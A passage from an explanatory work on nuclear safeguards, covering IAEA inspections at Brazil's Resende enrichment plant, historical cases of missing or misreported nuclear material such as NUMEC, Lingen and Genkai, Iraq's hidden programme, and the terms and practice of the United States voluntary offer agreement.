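In 2004, Brazil was preparing to open an enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro. Its operator was the state-owned Indústrias Nucleares do Brasil (INB), and the Brazilian navy had designed its centrifuges. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005) recounts that inspectors who came in April could not view much of the plant. Brazil said it was protecting its technology from industrial competitors.

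Brazilian officials claimed their equipment was up to 30 per cent more efficient than earlier technology, according to the Arms Control Association. They offered to let inspectors test uranium entering and leaving the plant, and the area around it. But tests at the boundary had the same weakness as the outside checks at Almelo, because they could miss uranium the operator had not declared.

*Brazil as Litmus Test*, by Squassoni and Fite, reports that Brazil feared two hours' notice would not give it enough time to cover the sensitive parts of its centrifuges. Brazil wanted to keep them covered permanently, while the IAEA wanted to see more of the hall. Brazil said its design had a significant commercial advantage because it used two magnetic bearings instead of one.

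In October, Brazil let inspectors see the pipes and valves but kept other centrifuge components behind panels. Dawn's *UN experts inspect Brazilian N-plant* (2004) reports that the head of Brazil's nuclear energy commission said the visit would let inspectors judge whether the plant matched the design information Brazil had supplied. In November, the IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, announced an agreement in principle. He was confident it would allow credible inspections and still protect commercially sensitive information.

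Squassoni and Fite report that Brazil could apparently keep the bearings covered in the first module of four cascades, but had to redesign the casings for later modules. The IAEA also planned extra surveillance and containment where uranium gas entered and left the cascades. These measures partly made up for what inspectors could not see, because an operator enriching undeclared uranium would still have to feed it in and take it out somewhere.

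Inspectors could still check the declared uranium, compare the visible piping with the plans and look for unreported connections. They could not see enough of the machines to judge independently how well they worked. Squassoni and Fite note that this secrecy left the plant's actual efficiency unknown. If a plant can enrich more uranium than inspectors expect, its operator may have spare capacity to misuse, so surveillance of the feed and withdrawal points becomes more important.

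Some critics doubted that Brazil was protecting trade secrets. The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* argues that Brazil was more likely hiding where its centrifuge design came from. It cites evidence that Brazil had help from several experts, including Karl-Heinz Schaab, a former employee of a German firm that developed centrifuges for the European enrichment company Urenco. Brazilian officials insisted that the technology was entirely their own.

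The panels alone could not settle that argument, because they would hide a copied bearing as well as an original one. But inspectors did not need to know who invented the bearing to check whether Brazil was diverting uranium. The more serious effect of the secrecy was probably to weaken confidence in Brazil's intentions. Brazil had run a secret nuclear weapons programme until the late 1980s, and it had not accepted the Additional Protocol, which would have given inspectors wider access.

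The first cascade at Resende opened in 2006, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *INB completes first stage of uranium enrichment plant*. The IAEA inspects Brazil's plants together with the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Peixoto (2008), in *Safeguards in Latin American Countries*, lists surveillance cameras at the commercial enrichment plant among the equipment the two agencies share.

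Joint inspections by ABACC and the IAEA in Brazil and Argentina in 2024 included unannounced and short-notice visits, according to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). In October 2025, ABACC reported that six inspectors from each agency had since trained together in the procedures for Brazil's enrichment plants, partly at Resende. INB has finished the first stage of the Resende plant and is preparing a second stage, with 30 more cascades.

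## What happens when a company's or a state's accounts are wrong

Most wrong figures in nuclear accounts are harmless. A clerk may mistype an enrichment level or a scale may drift, and at a large plant measurement error alone can leave many kilograms unexplained. The state corrects its report and the matter ends there. But sometimes uranium is actually missing, and the safeguards agreement specifies what the state and the IAEA must do.

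### From a missing drum to the Security Council

Staff at the fuel plant might count the drums in the powder store and find one fewer than the ledger shows. If the missing drum holds more uranium than the loss limit in the plant's licence, the company must tell the NRC immediately. Under paragraph 68 of the IAEA's INFCIRC/153 template, the government must then send a special report "without delay" instead of waiting for the monthly accounts. It must also send one if the containment has unexpectedly changed in a way that would let someone remove material, such as a hole in the store's wall, even if no drum is missing.

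A state must report a loss only when an unusual incident leads it to believe that it has lost, or may have lost, more than the agreed limit. If the company has concealed the loss, the state has nothing to report. Many discrepancies therefore come up in the ordinary accounts. The IAEA can ask the state to clarify any report, and on routine inspections it can check the explanation for missing material. If it still finds the information inadequate, it can ask for a special inspection, with access beyond the routine limits, but it has very rarely done so.

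The matter then goes to the IAEA's Board of Governors. Under paragraph 18, the Board can call on a state to take any action that is "essential and urgent" for verification, such as opening a store to inspectors. The state cannot delay the action by starting arbitration over whether the IAEA was entitled to ask for it.

Under paragraph 19, the Board needs to find only that the IAEA "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion", not that the state diverted anything. It must first consider how much assurance the existing safeguards provide and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. But the state has to supply an explanation that inspectors can check, and it cannot take the Board's finding to arbitration.

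Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, the Board can report a non-compliant state to all IAEA members, the United Nations Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does not correct the problem within a reasonable time, the Board can stop IAEA assistance and call for the return of material and equipment supplied through the agency. The IAEA can also suspend the state's rights as a member. These penalties are mild for a country with its own nuclear industry. The Security Council can impose economic sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them.

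North Korea went through almost the whole sequence in a year. In May 1992 it declared that it had once separated about 90 grams of plutonium. The IAEA's samples indicated that it had done so more than once, and North Korea's explanations did not resolve the difference. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste, and North Korea refused. On 1 April the Board found it in breach of its agreement and reported it to the Security Council. The Council called on North Korea to comply, but inspectors still did not get into the two sites. The IAEA had established fairly quickly that it could not vouch for North Korea's accounts, but it could not make the government correct them.

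All these measures apply to governments. What happens to a company depends on national or Euratom law, and on how hard the authority looks.

### NUMEC's missing uranium

From 1959 the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC), a private company, made reactor fuel in Apollo, Pennsylvania. It worked partly with highly enriched uranium leased from the government. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both regulated the company and promoted the nuclear industry. The NRC later took over the AEC's licensing work. The IAEA did not inspect the plant, so the case was purely domestic.

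Mattson's *The NUMEC Affair* traces the case through declassified documents. In early 1965 the AEC's Oak Ridge office found a shortage during a routine inventory of the leased uranium. That November the AEC sent its own accounting experts, who supervised a second inventory of the whole plant. They concluded that 178 kg of uranium-235, or about seven significant quantities, had gone missing since the plant opened. Known processing losses could explain 84 kg of this, which left 93.8 kg unexplained.

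NUMEC was missing 61 kg of highly enriched uranium from one contract with Westinghouse, 6 per cent of the total. The IAEA now expects a standard error of 0.3 per cent of throughput at a uranium fuel plant, so measurement error is unlikely to explain the whole loss. A plant that let uranium escape in its waste and kept poor records might lose that much, and NUMEC maintained that processing losses accounted for all of it.

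NUMEC paid for the missing uranium. The AEC valued the 61 kg at $736,600, or about $12,000 per kilogram. At that rate, the unexplained 93.8 kg would have cost about $1.1 million. A bill that large gives an honest company a good reason to be careful, but a government that wanted a bomb might be willing to pay it.

In February 1966 the AEC's staff told the commissioners that the accounting system rested on "a presumption of honesty and financial responsibility" and might not reveal a deliberate diversion. NUMEC sent 936 pounds (425 kg) of uranium abroad under 28 contracts, and Courthouse News reports that the AEC also had to rely heavily on the shipper and receiver to tell the truth about where it went.

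Even so, the AEC decided that month that it had no grounds for asking the FBI to investigate. The FBI interviewed NUMEC's president, Zalman Shapiro, in June 1966 about his business links with Israel, but did not ask him about the uranium. It investigated him again in 1968 at the CIA's request, and stopped the following year. In 1976, 11 years after the AEC discovered the shortage, the attorney general told President Ford that because the FBI had not investigated the loss, the Justice Department could not say there was no evidence to support a criminal charge. A new investigation followed, but the department never prosecuted Shapiro, who denied any diversion.

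Investigators suspected that the uranium had gone to Israel's nuclear weapons programme. The CIA reportedly found highly enriched uranium near Israel's Dimona reactor that came from the enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, which supplied NUMEC. A former NUMEC employee told the FBI in 1980 that one night in 1965 he had seen armed strangers at the NUMEC plant loading what looked like uranium canisters onto a truck.

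This evidence is open to doubt. The employee spoke 15 years after the event, and after the plant's later owner had fired him. The United States had also legally supplied Israel with highly enriched uranium for a research reactor. Mattson replies that this fuel was 93 per cent enriched, while the sample from near Dimona was 97.7 per cent enriched, a level that the United States used only for naval fuel. But the CIA has not released its original records, so outsiders cannot check the measurement. In 1977 President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, told him that for each piece of evidence that suggested a diversion, another suggested the opposite.

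A secret 1978 review for Congress did not settle the question either, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified* (2010). In *Did Israel steal bomb-grade uranium from the United States?* (2014), Gilinsky and Mattson write that the evidence persuaded them that Israel stole uranium from the plant. Mattson's own summary of the documents is more cautious. He calls the evidence strong but "not incontrovertible", which seems right.

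No one can tell from the accounts alone whether missing material was stolen or lost through carelessness. At the Tokai plant in Japan, the operator later recovered some of the missing material when it cleaned out the equipment. At Apollo, the NRC expected 337 kg to remain unaccounted for even after workers had dismantled the plant. Uranium stuck in the equipment therefore cannot explain most of the loss there, but uranium that left the plant in waste would be as hard to find as stolen uranium.

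### Three boxes from Lingen

Advanced Nuclear Fuels (ANF), which ran a fuel factory at Lingen in West Germany, lost track of much less uranium and recovered it untouched. But the European Commission used the direct power that Euratom's law gave it over the company.

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990 relating to a procedure in application* (1990) describes the mistake. On 8 May 1990, workers moved a pallet with two containers out of the store to remove one box of uranium pellets. They put the pallet down near the empty containers and forgot about it, with three full boxes still in the two containers. Three days later, another employee was preparing a shipment of 72 empty containers for ANF's American parent company. He saw that the two containers on the pallet had radioactive material warning labels, but he assumed from their location that they were empty and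 replaced the labels with ones for empty containers.

The uranium went by lorry to Luxembourg and then by cargo plane to Seattle. It arrived at the parent company's plant in Richland, Washington, on 15 May, where staff found it during a routine radiation check. The seals showed that nobody had removed anything from the boxes. ANF told the Commission the next day.

The boxes held about 147 kg of uranium oxide, enriched to 2.7 or 3.95 per cent. That is equivalent to about 130 kg of uranium, the figure a British member of parliament used in Hansard (1991). It contained about 4.6 kg of uranium-235, or 6 per cent of a significant quantity. In effective kilograms, the shipment was small:

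44 × 0.027² + 86 × 0.0395² = 0.17 effective kilograms

Euratom's general rules required advance notice only for exports above one effective kilogram, but the particular safeguard provisions that the Commission set for the Lingen plant in 1985 required notice of smaller exports too. ANF had therefore broken a rule specific to its plant, as well as the general rules on keeping records.

The Commission accepted that ANF had not meant to divert anything. The plant's yearly stocktaking had found a difference of only about 0.1 per cent of its stock. But the Commission was concerned that the plant had no second check to catch a series of careless mistakes.

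The Euratom Treaty provides four penalties: a warning, the loss of financial or technical help, up to four months under outside administration, and the removal of nuclear material. The Commission thought a warning too mild and chose four months of administration, covering only safeguards. In a second decision (European Commission, 1990), it appointed the administrators with the German government's agreement. They could enter any office, read any document and give instructions to managers and staff.

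ANF challenged both decisions in October. An appeal normally suspends such a penalty, but the court can order the company to comply in the meantime. The European Court of Justice's *Order of the Court* (1990) ordered ANF to comply on 7 December, two weeks before the four months ended. ANF had argued that the Commission could simply have sent inspectors, though it did not oppose letting the administration continue to its end. The company had received more than 350 consignments from its parent since 1979 and returned the empty containers without a similar mistake. The court gave more weight to the fact that ANF had not noticed the uranium was missing until someone else told it.

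ANF also lost the main case. It had argued that the Commission could penalise only an ongoing infringement and that the penalty was disproportionate, according to the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber) 21 January 1993* (1993).

Four months of outside control seems severe for 4.6 kg of uranium-235 that came to no harm. But the amount was a matter of luck, since the employee would presumably have relabelled a fuller container in the same way. ANF itself chose a simple remedy, which was to mark emptied boxes and check every outgoing container for radiation, much as its parent company did when containers arrived.

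### The uranium that never reached Milan

The 1968 loss also began with private companies, but these had planned it, and the authority that discovered it could do little. *Uranium*, a 1977 investigation in Time magazine, covers most of the story. In March 1968 Asmara Chemie, a small West German chemical company with no record of buying uranium, ordered 200 tons of yellowcake (a concentrate made from uranium ore) from a Belgian mining firm for $3.7 million.

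Asmara said it needed the uranium as a catalyst. It first proposed having the material treated in Morocco, but that would have required permission to export it from the European Community. In August, Time reports, the two companies told the Community that the uranium would go to SAICA, a paint company in Milan that had never used uranium either. On paper, the uranium would stay inside the Community, even though it would travel by sea. Euratom approved the sale without investigating Asmara.

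The freighter *Scheersberg A* left Antwerp for Genoa on 17 November with 560 drums of yellowcake, and docked in Turkey fifteen days later without them. *Time* concluded that Israeli intelligence had secretly owned the ship and arranged the purchase to obtain uranium for the reactor at Dimona. Israel denied responsibility.

Euratom discovered the loss through a routine comparison of the sender's and receiver's records. Euratom asked SAICA about two months after the ship sailed whether the uranium had arrived, and SAICA said no. If SAICA had falsely confirmed the delivery, the accounts would have balanced until an inspector went to Milan to look for the drums.

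The comparison could show that the uranium was missing, but not where it had gone. Euratom had direct legal power over the companies, but no police powers to pursue a ship or search an office. After a few months it asked Western security services for help. Time reports that West Germany opened an investigation in 1969 and abruptly stopped it. It also reports that Israel had relied on West German government assurances that it could disguise the purchase as a private deal. Officials in Bonn would neither confirm nor deny this. If the report is right, one of the governments Euratom depended on for help had an interest in the inquiry failing.

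The public learned of the loss only in 1977, when Paul Leventhal, a former lawyer for a US Senate committee, disclosed it at a conference. That May, Guido Brunner, a member of the European Commission, answered a question about it in the European Parliament (Brunner 1977, *Statement by Dr. Guido Brunner, Member of the Commission*).

American officials reacted calmly to the news because yellowcake needs a lot of processing before anyone can use it in a weapon. But the IAEA now counts 10 tonnes of natural uranium as one significant quantity, and the ship carried well over a dozen such quantities.

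INFCIRC/153, completed in 1971, would have added little protection. Full accounting starts only when uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich, and yellowcake usually is not. Before that stage, a state without nuclear weapons generally just tells the IAEA how much it imports and how much it exports to other such states. It does not have to report even that if the uranium is for a "specifically non-nuclear" purpose, and Asmara's story about a catalyst would have fitted that exception.

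### The 640 kg that Japan left out

In the Genkai case, the mistake arose in the government's own figures, and no material went missing. Between 9 and 12 March 2011, Kyushu Electric, a private Japanese utility, loaded fresh fuel containing 640 kg of plutonium into the third reactor at its Genkai plant. The earthquake that caused the Fukushima accident struck on 11 March, and the reactor did not restart. The fuel sat unused in the reactor until the company removed it in March 2013.

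Japan publishes a yearly statement of its civilian plutonium and sends the figures to the IAEA. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *An error in Japan's civilian plutonium declarations* (2014), the figures for the end of 2011 and the end of 2012 included 959 kg of plutonium in fresh fuel at power stations but left out 640 kg in fuel inside the Genkai reactor. The omitted plutonium was 40 per cent of the correct total of 1,599 kg.

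An official at the Japan Atomic Energy Commission, which prepares the statement, said that fuel inside a reactor was exempt from reporting, according to The Japan Times' *Japan failed to report 640 kg of nuclear fuel to IAEA* (2014). The exemption makes sense for a running reactor, because used fuel soon becomes so radioactive that a thief would struggle to handle it. But this reactor had not run, so its 640 kg of plutonium, enough for about 80 bombs, was as easy to handle as the plutonium in the station's store.

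Neither the Japanese government nor the IAEA made the discrepancy public. Masafumi Takubo, a member of the International Panel on Fissile Materials, reported it on a nuclear information website. Japan included the plutonium in its next statement, released in September 2014. The panel's *Japan's 2013 plutonium report* (2014) attributes 640 kg of an apparent 2,904 kg increase in Japan's total stock to the correction.

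The omission does not show that Kyushu Electric or IAEA inspectors had lost track of the fuel. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *MOX fuel in Japan* (2014) notes that Japan makes these statements under a voluntary arrangement from 1997. The IAEA circulates the statements without verifying them, and they are separate from the accounts Japan must keep under its safeguards agreement. But their purpose is to reassure other countries about Japan's plutonium, and an error of 80 significant quantities undermines that reassurance even when no fuel is missing.

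### Iraq's second set of activities

In all these cases, comparing the records with the material, or with somebody else's records, could reveal the problem. In Iraq before 1991, however, the records that the IAEA checked were largely right. Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement from 1972. Inspectors visited its main nuclear research centre, at Tuwaitha near Baghdad, about twice a year and counted the highly enriched fuel for its research reactors. They found it all there in November 1990, after Iraq's invasion of Kuwait.

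Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb. Its main method used large magnets to separate the isotopes, and it had built a plant for this at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. It extracted uranium from domestic phosphate ore, which it did not have to account for under INFCIRC/153 because safeguards do not apply to mining and ore processing. It then purified the uranium at an undeclared plant near Mosul, at which point it should have declared the material but did not.

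The material balance could not reveal the secret work, because uranium that the state never declared appears nowhere in it and the declared accounts still balance. Some of the work even took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that contained no declared material and that routine inspectors therefore had no right to enter.

A stricter state authority could not have exposed Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, because the government itself ran it. The Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission, which dealt with the IAEA, employed many of the programme's scientists. Its officials could not have reported the programme without defying Saddam Hussein's government, which might have killed them for it.

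Inspectors uncovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War. In April 1991 the Security Council gave them the right to go anywhere in the country, and foreign governments supplied intelligence on where to look. In June inspectors photographed trucks carrying the magnet equipment away from a military base, while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme in July. On 18 July the IAEA's Board found that Iraq had broken its safeguards agreement, the first such finding against any state, and reported the breach to the Security Council.

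In 1995, Iraq disclosed that after invading Kuwait in August 1990 it had also begun preparing to take the highly enriched uranium out of its declared reactor fuel and make a bomb within months. Bombing in January 1991 interrupted the work. Inspectors would probably have noticed the missing fuel on their next visit, but visits were about six months apart, so that might have been too late.

The IAEA's first changes came in February 1992, when its Board confirmed that inspectors could seek special inspections at places a state had not declared. The Board also asked states to supply design information as soon as they decided to build a nuclear plant. The standard arrangements had let them wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so a state could build most of an enrichment plant without telling the IAEA.

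Broader changes needed new legal powers, and in May 1997 the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol. It would have required Iraq to declare its uranium extraction plant and its manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors already at Tuwaitha could have asked to enter the neighbouring buildings within two hours and taken wipe samples there. Tarmiya would have been harder to find, because Iraq could have left it out of its declarations, and the IAEA would first have needed a reason to ask about it.

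## The United States voluntary offer agreement

Iraq broke an agreement that required it to declare all its nuclear material. The United States has no such duty because it is a nuclear-weapon state, but it opened private plants to the IAEA under a voluntary offer agreement (INFCIRC/288) that took effect in December 1980. It did so in response to a complaint about commercial fairness, which explains most of the agreement's unusual features.

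### The 1967 bargain

The IAEA inspected a few American plants before the treaty existed. In 1962 the United States agreed to inspections at three research reactors and a small power station in Piqua, Ohio, and in 1964 it added the Yankee Rowe power station in Massachusetts. The purpose was to train inspectors and test new methods, according to Hanks's NRC slides, *Implementation of IAEA Safeguards within the United States*.

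During the treaty negotiations in 1967, Japan and the members of the European Community without nuclear weapons objected on commercial grounds to a clause that would subject their plants, but not American ones, to inspection. Inspections might interrupt production, and inspectors might give away trade secrets they learned in the plants. American competitors would face neither risk. The State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, in *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, recounts that negotiators failed to find treaty wording that would also cover the nuclear-armed states. By the end of the year the dispute had become a serious obstacle to the treaty.

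On 2 December 1967, President Johnson announced that the United States was not asking any country to accept safeguards that it would not accept itself. He said that once safeguards applied under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States would let the IAEA apply them to all American nuclear activities except those "with direct national security significance". In the passage that mattered most to foreign companies, which Carter (1978) quotes in *International Atomic Energy Agency Message to the Senate Transmitting an Agreement*, Johnson promised access to activities "both governmental and private", including the fuel in reactors that utilities owned and the plants that made and reprocessed that fuel. Britain announced a similar offer two days later.

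The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation calls the two offers instrumental in winning over the main industrial states. This is the American government's own account, but West Germany and Japan also publicly stressed the offers' importance. Both countries still delayed ratification until they had also won limits on inspection and special terms for their own authorities.

### Who would pay for the inspections

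Applying safeguards to everything Johnson had offered would have been very expensive for the IAEA. The committee that drafted the INFCIRC/153 template recognised that the United States and Britain had as many eligible plants as all the states without nuclear weapons combined. Inspecting every eligible plant in the two countries would have doubled the IAEA's safeguards budget, and the extra money would have been spent on checking states that already had nuclear weapons.

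Australia led a group of states that proposed a cheaper way to achieve the same commercial purpose. The IAEA would fully inspect only those American and British plants that had an advanced design or were sensitive in international competition, and would apply lesser measures at the others. Italy, Japan and West Germany endorsed the idea, which suited them because a Japanese fuel manufacturer, for example, had much more reason to care whether inspectors visited its American competitors than whether they visited an old reactor that sold electricity to nearby towns.

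The preamble to the final agreement gives its purpose as showing other states that safeguards would not put them at a commercial disadvantage, and calls for the IAEA to spend no more than that purpose requires. When the Board of Governors approved the text in September 1976, the Director General confirmed that the IAEA would choose plants by Australia's criteria. The Senate consented unanimously in July 1980, and the agreement came into force that December, 13 years after Johnson's speech.

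### What each side decides

The United States draws up a list, usually called the eligible facilities list, of facilities that have no direct national security significance. Under Article 1 of the agreement it can add or remove facilities "as it deems appropriate", and nobody outside the government can challenge an omission. A committee chaired by the NRC, with members from the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and Commerce, oversees the process. The government updates the list each year after a security review.

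The IAEA then selects plants from the list without needing US consent, and it can drop a plant at any time. A company cannot volunteer a plant or refuse selection, and Part 75 of the NRC's rules binds the company once the NRC notifies it of the selection.

Article 3 requires the IAEA to follow the same procedures at a selected plant as at similar plants in states without nuclear weapons. Much of the agreement therefore repeats INFCIRC/153 almost word for word, including the rules on records and trade secrets. Article 3 was essential to the bargain because a cursory inspection of an American fuel plant would not have reassured a German company that had inspectors counting its nuclear material.

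The United States also had to consider fairness among its own companies. If the IAEA repeatedly inspected one American fuel manufacturer but never its rival, the inspected company would face the same kind of disadvantage that the agreement was meant to prevent for foreign companies. Article 2 therefore requires the IAEA to take account of the American government's duty to avoid discrimination between "commercial firms similarly situated". The United States and the IAEA have to agree on how the IAEA does this.

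The American agreement differs most from INFCIRC/153 in what it lets the state do with its material. Safeguards under a comprehensive agreement are meant to detect diversion to weapons, while those under Article 28 of the American agreement are meant to detect the withdrawal of material from a selected plant "other than in accordance with the terms of this Agreement". Under those terms, the United States may withdraw material for any purpose, including weapons.

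Suppose the IAEA has selected the fuel plant that received the cylinder on 3 March. If the government wants to move the cylinder to a military site, it must notify the IAEA beforehand, and safeguards end when the cylinder leaves. If the cylinder goes to another listed plant that the IAEA has not selected, the company records an ordinary shipment and the IAEA stops following the material, because the agreement covers only material in selected plants. INFCIRC/288 does not forbid military use, but a supplier country may have done so in its own trade agreement with the United States.

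The government can also remove the whole plant from the list. It must normally tell the IAEA in advance which plant it is removing, when, and how much material is inside. In "exceptional circumstances" it can skip the advance notice.

Three other provisions make the American commitment weaker or stronger than it first appears:

- Under a comprehensive agreement, the Board can report a state to the Security Council if the IAEA cannot verify that no diversion has taken place. Article 18 of the American agreement requires the Board to determine that the United States has actually failed to comply. An unexplained shortage at an American plant would probably not be enough by itself.
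- Either side can ask to modify the agreement so that it keeps serving its original purpose. If they cannot agree on the changes, either can end it with six months' notice, and the United States would remain a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.
- Article 22 sets a minimum. The United States had earlier safeguards agreements covering particular material, and it undertook to suspend them while the new one was in force. In return, the material under safeguards must always at least match, in amount and composition, what those earlier agreements would have covered.

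### Plants that only report

Australia and several other states wanted every eligible American plant to share the burden of safeguards. Under an early proposal, plants that the IAEA had not selected for inspection would still have kept accounts and submitted design information and reports. The IAEA worried that the paperwork would overwhelm its staff. The negotiators therefore let it select a second group of plants, as many or as few as it liked, that would report without routine inspection. The rules are in a separate protocol, which American officials call the reporting protocol. Hanks describes it as unique to the United States.

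A company whose plant is selected under the protocol does much of the same paperwork as one whose plant is inspected. It describes the plant's design and keeps records for at least five years. The government sends the IAEA a report on each month's inventory changes and a material balance after each stocktaking, each within the usual 30 days. Inspectors can visit to check the design information if the IAEA gives at least a week's notice, but they do not measure uranium.

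The IAEA can check these reports for consistency and ask for clarification, but it cannot tell from them if the scale at the fuel plant reads too high. That would be a serious gap in a state without nuclear weapons, but it matters less in the United States because the government could lawfully take the same uranium for weapons after sending a notice.

The protocol is also useful as an intermediate stage. When inspections at a plant end, the IAEA can move it to reporting only, and most of the existing paperwork carries over. The IAEA can also move a reporting-only plant to full inspection without starting negotiations over.

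### Rotation among private plants, 1981 to 1988

When the agreement took effect, the United States gave the IAEA a list of more than 200 facilities. In early 1981 the IAEA selected two commercial power reactors and one commercial fuel plant for inspection. Inspectors made ad hoc visits while the two sides negotiated the facility attachments, which came into force in early 1982. The IAEA then selected two more fuel plants under the reporting protocol.

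About every two years until 1988, the IAEA moved its inspections to a different fuel plant and two different power reactors, and released the ones it had been inspecting. This rotation was a sensible way to treat companies equally, because no company had inspectors indefinitely and each fuel manufacturer had to assume that its turn would come. By the end of 1984 the IAEA had selected every commercial plant in the country that made fuel for power reactors, either for inspection or for reporting.

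Reactors bore a far lighter burden, since the IAEA inspected only six in all. This probably did little harm to the bargain, because utilities mostly supplied customers on their own grids, while the fuel companies sold a manufactured product and had processes to keep secret.

The terms varied from plant to plant, however. Hanks, in *IAEA Safeguards at United States Commercial Nuclear Facilities and Locations*, notes that officials negotiated the fuel plants' attachments independently of one another, with inconsistent results. Officials later put considerable effort into revising them. Two competing manufacturers could therefore have had different duties under the same agreement, which is hard to reconcile with the promise of equal treatment.

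The IAEA also selected two government facilities in these years. In August 1981 it chose a closed research reactor that stored plutonium, to meet an older commitment to safeguard 2 kg of the material. The second was the centrifuge enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, which the United States added to the list in July 1983 and the IAEA selected the following month. Inspectors made unannounced visits to the plant's cascade halls under the rules that the centrifuge countries had just agreed for protecting their technology. The Department of Energy cancelled the project in June 1985, removed the nuclear material in July and then took the plant off the list.

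The Portsmouth case comes closest to what Australia intended. The plant had an advanced design, other countries' enrichment companies also had to admit inspectors, and the United States accepted the same intrusion within months of the international compromise. The case is less useful as evidence about private industry because the government owned the plant.

### Surplus weapons material after 1993

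In September 1993 President Clinton announced that the United States would place nuclear material it no longer needed for defence under IAEA safeguards. This shifted inspections towards government sites, which stored most of the material, including highly enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and plutonium at Hanford, Washington, and Rocky Flats, Colorado.

Private industry was still involved, because the IAEA inspected highly enriched uranium at a plant in Lynchburg, Virginia, that belonged to the company BWXT. Some of the uranium came from American defence stocks, and the United States had brought some of it from Kazakhstan in 1994.

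Hanks counts roughly 200 inspections between 1980 and 1993 (about 15 a year) and roughly 600 between 1993 and 2009 (nearly 40 a year). The United States paid for the later inspections, so they did not take money from inspections in states without nuclear weapons.

The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation describes the initiative as a demonstration that disarmament was transparent and irreversible. "Transparent" is fair, but "irreversible" is too strong for anything that rests on INFCIRC/288 alone, since the agreement lets the United States withdraw material from safeguards if it gives notice. Inspectors could confirm that the plutonium was still in the vault, and their reports would have revealed a reversal, but they had no legal means to prevent one.

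### The list and the plants under safeguards today

The government publishes the part of the list that covers NRC licensees. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *U.S. Facilities Eligible for IAEA Safeguards* (2018) has 249 numbered entries:

| Type of facility | Entries |
|---|---|
| Power reactors, operating or shut down | 113 |
| Power reactors under construction or not yet begun | 12 |
| Research and test reactors | 30 |
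| Separate storage, almost all for spent fuel | 75 |
| Fuel fabrication | 4 |
| Conversion | 3 |
| Enrichment | 1 |
| Other | 11 |

The total makes the offer look larger than it is, because many of the storage entries are for spent fuel at power stations already listed as reactors, and 12 entries are for reactors that did not yet exist. One of the research reactors, at Idaho State University, has a power of 5 watts. Only eight entries are for plants that convert, enrich or fabricate nuclear material, where most of the commercial secrets are.

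The security exclusion can also cover only part of a private factory. The Westinghouse fuel plant in South Carolina is on the list except for the areas used for work on rods for producing tritium, a gas used in nuclear weapons. The entry for Global Nuclear Fuel's plant in North Carolina excludes laser enrichment work. In both cases the company would have to keep inspectors out of one part of the site and admit them to the rest.

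In September 2021, Hanks estimated that the whole list had about 300 facilities, including those in a nonpublic Department of Energy section. By his count, the IAEA had selected 21 facilities since 1981.

Two Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) web pages, both last updated on 2 December 2020, give slightly different totals for the private plants the IAEA has inspected. *U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement* puts the total at twelve licensed facilities since 1980. *NRC's Role in Implementing International Safeguards* puts it at thirteen, all between 1980 and 2005: six power reactors, five fuel plants and two projects that diluted highly enriched uranium to make it unusable in weapons.

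The most likely explanation is that both dilution projects took place at the Lynchburg plant, where Hanks lists uranium from two sources. That would make thirteen selections at twelve plants. The figures are still slightly uncertain, because Hanks lists six fuel plants for the years before 1993, one more than the NRC page lists for the whole period.

IAEA inspectors have carried out routine inspections at about a dozen licensed plants in four decades, and at none after 2005. In 2021 the only American facility under routine inspection was a government plutonium store, the K-Area at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Four private plants submitted reports but were not inspected: the Westinghouse and Global Nuclear Fuel factories, Framatome's fuel factory in Richland, Washington, and Urenco's centrifuge enrichment plant in Eunice, New Mexico.

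The Additional Protocol, in force in the United States since 2009, also covers companies that the IAEA has not selected, subject to its own national security exclusion. By 2021 the IAEA had used the Protocol's wider access in the United States only twice, both times in 2010, to visit an Areva fuel plant in Lynchburg and a metals company, Global Advanced Metals, in Pennsylvania.

### What compliance costs

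The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Collection* (2025) gave the earlier estimate of 3,234 hours a year under Part 75. By April 2026, the Commission's *Information Collection* (2026) had raised the estimate to 4,026 hours across 11 respondents. That averages about 366 hours per respondent, and the national total is equivalent to about two full-time employees.

The average is a poor guide to what a fuel factory spends. The estimate includes about six holders of small amounts of nuclear material in Puerto Rico and other Caribbean territories, which come under a separate safeguards agreement connected with Latin America's nuclear-weapon-free zone. Hanks's slides list an ironworks in Puerto Rico and a hospital campus among them. These holders must report whether or not the IAEA selects them, a duty that nearly all nuclear power stations on the mainland do not have. The estimate excludes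 the hours the Caribbean holders spend on transfer and balance reports sent through the national database, which the government counts elsewhere.

Even if the four reporting plants account for most of the 4,026 hours, the burden is small for companies of their size. Plants under the reporting protocol receive no routine inspections, whereas a large fuel plant in a state without nuclear weapons could receive more than 100 inspector-days of them a year, with its staff on hand to open stores, move cylinders and take samples.

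### The British, French, Russian and Chinese offers

The other four nuclear powers made their own offers, and the IAEA describes the five agreements as covering "some or all" of each state's peaceful nuclear activities. The IAEA does not publish how many inspections it carries out under the agreements. The disarmament website Hiroshima for Peace lists the facilities that were under safeguards in 2022, based on the IAEA's annual report.

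| State | Facilities under IAEA safeguards in 2022 | Visits under the Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| United States | One storage facility | Allowed |
| Britain | One enrichment plant, two storage facilities | Allowed |
| France | One fuel plant, one reprocessing plant, one enrichment plant | Allowed |
| Russia | One storage facility | No provision |
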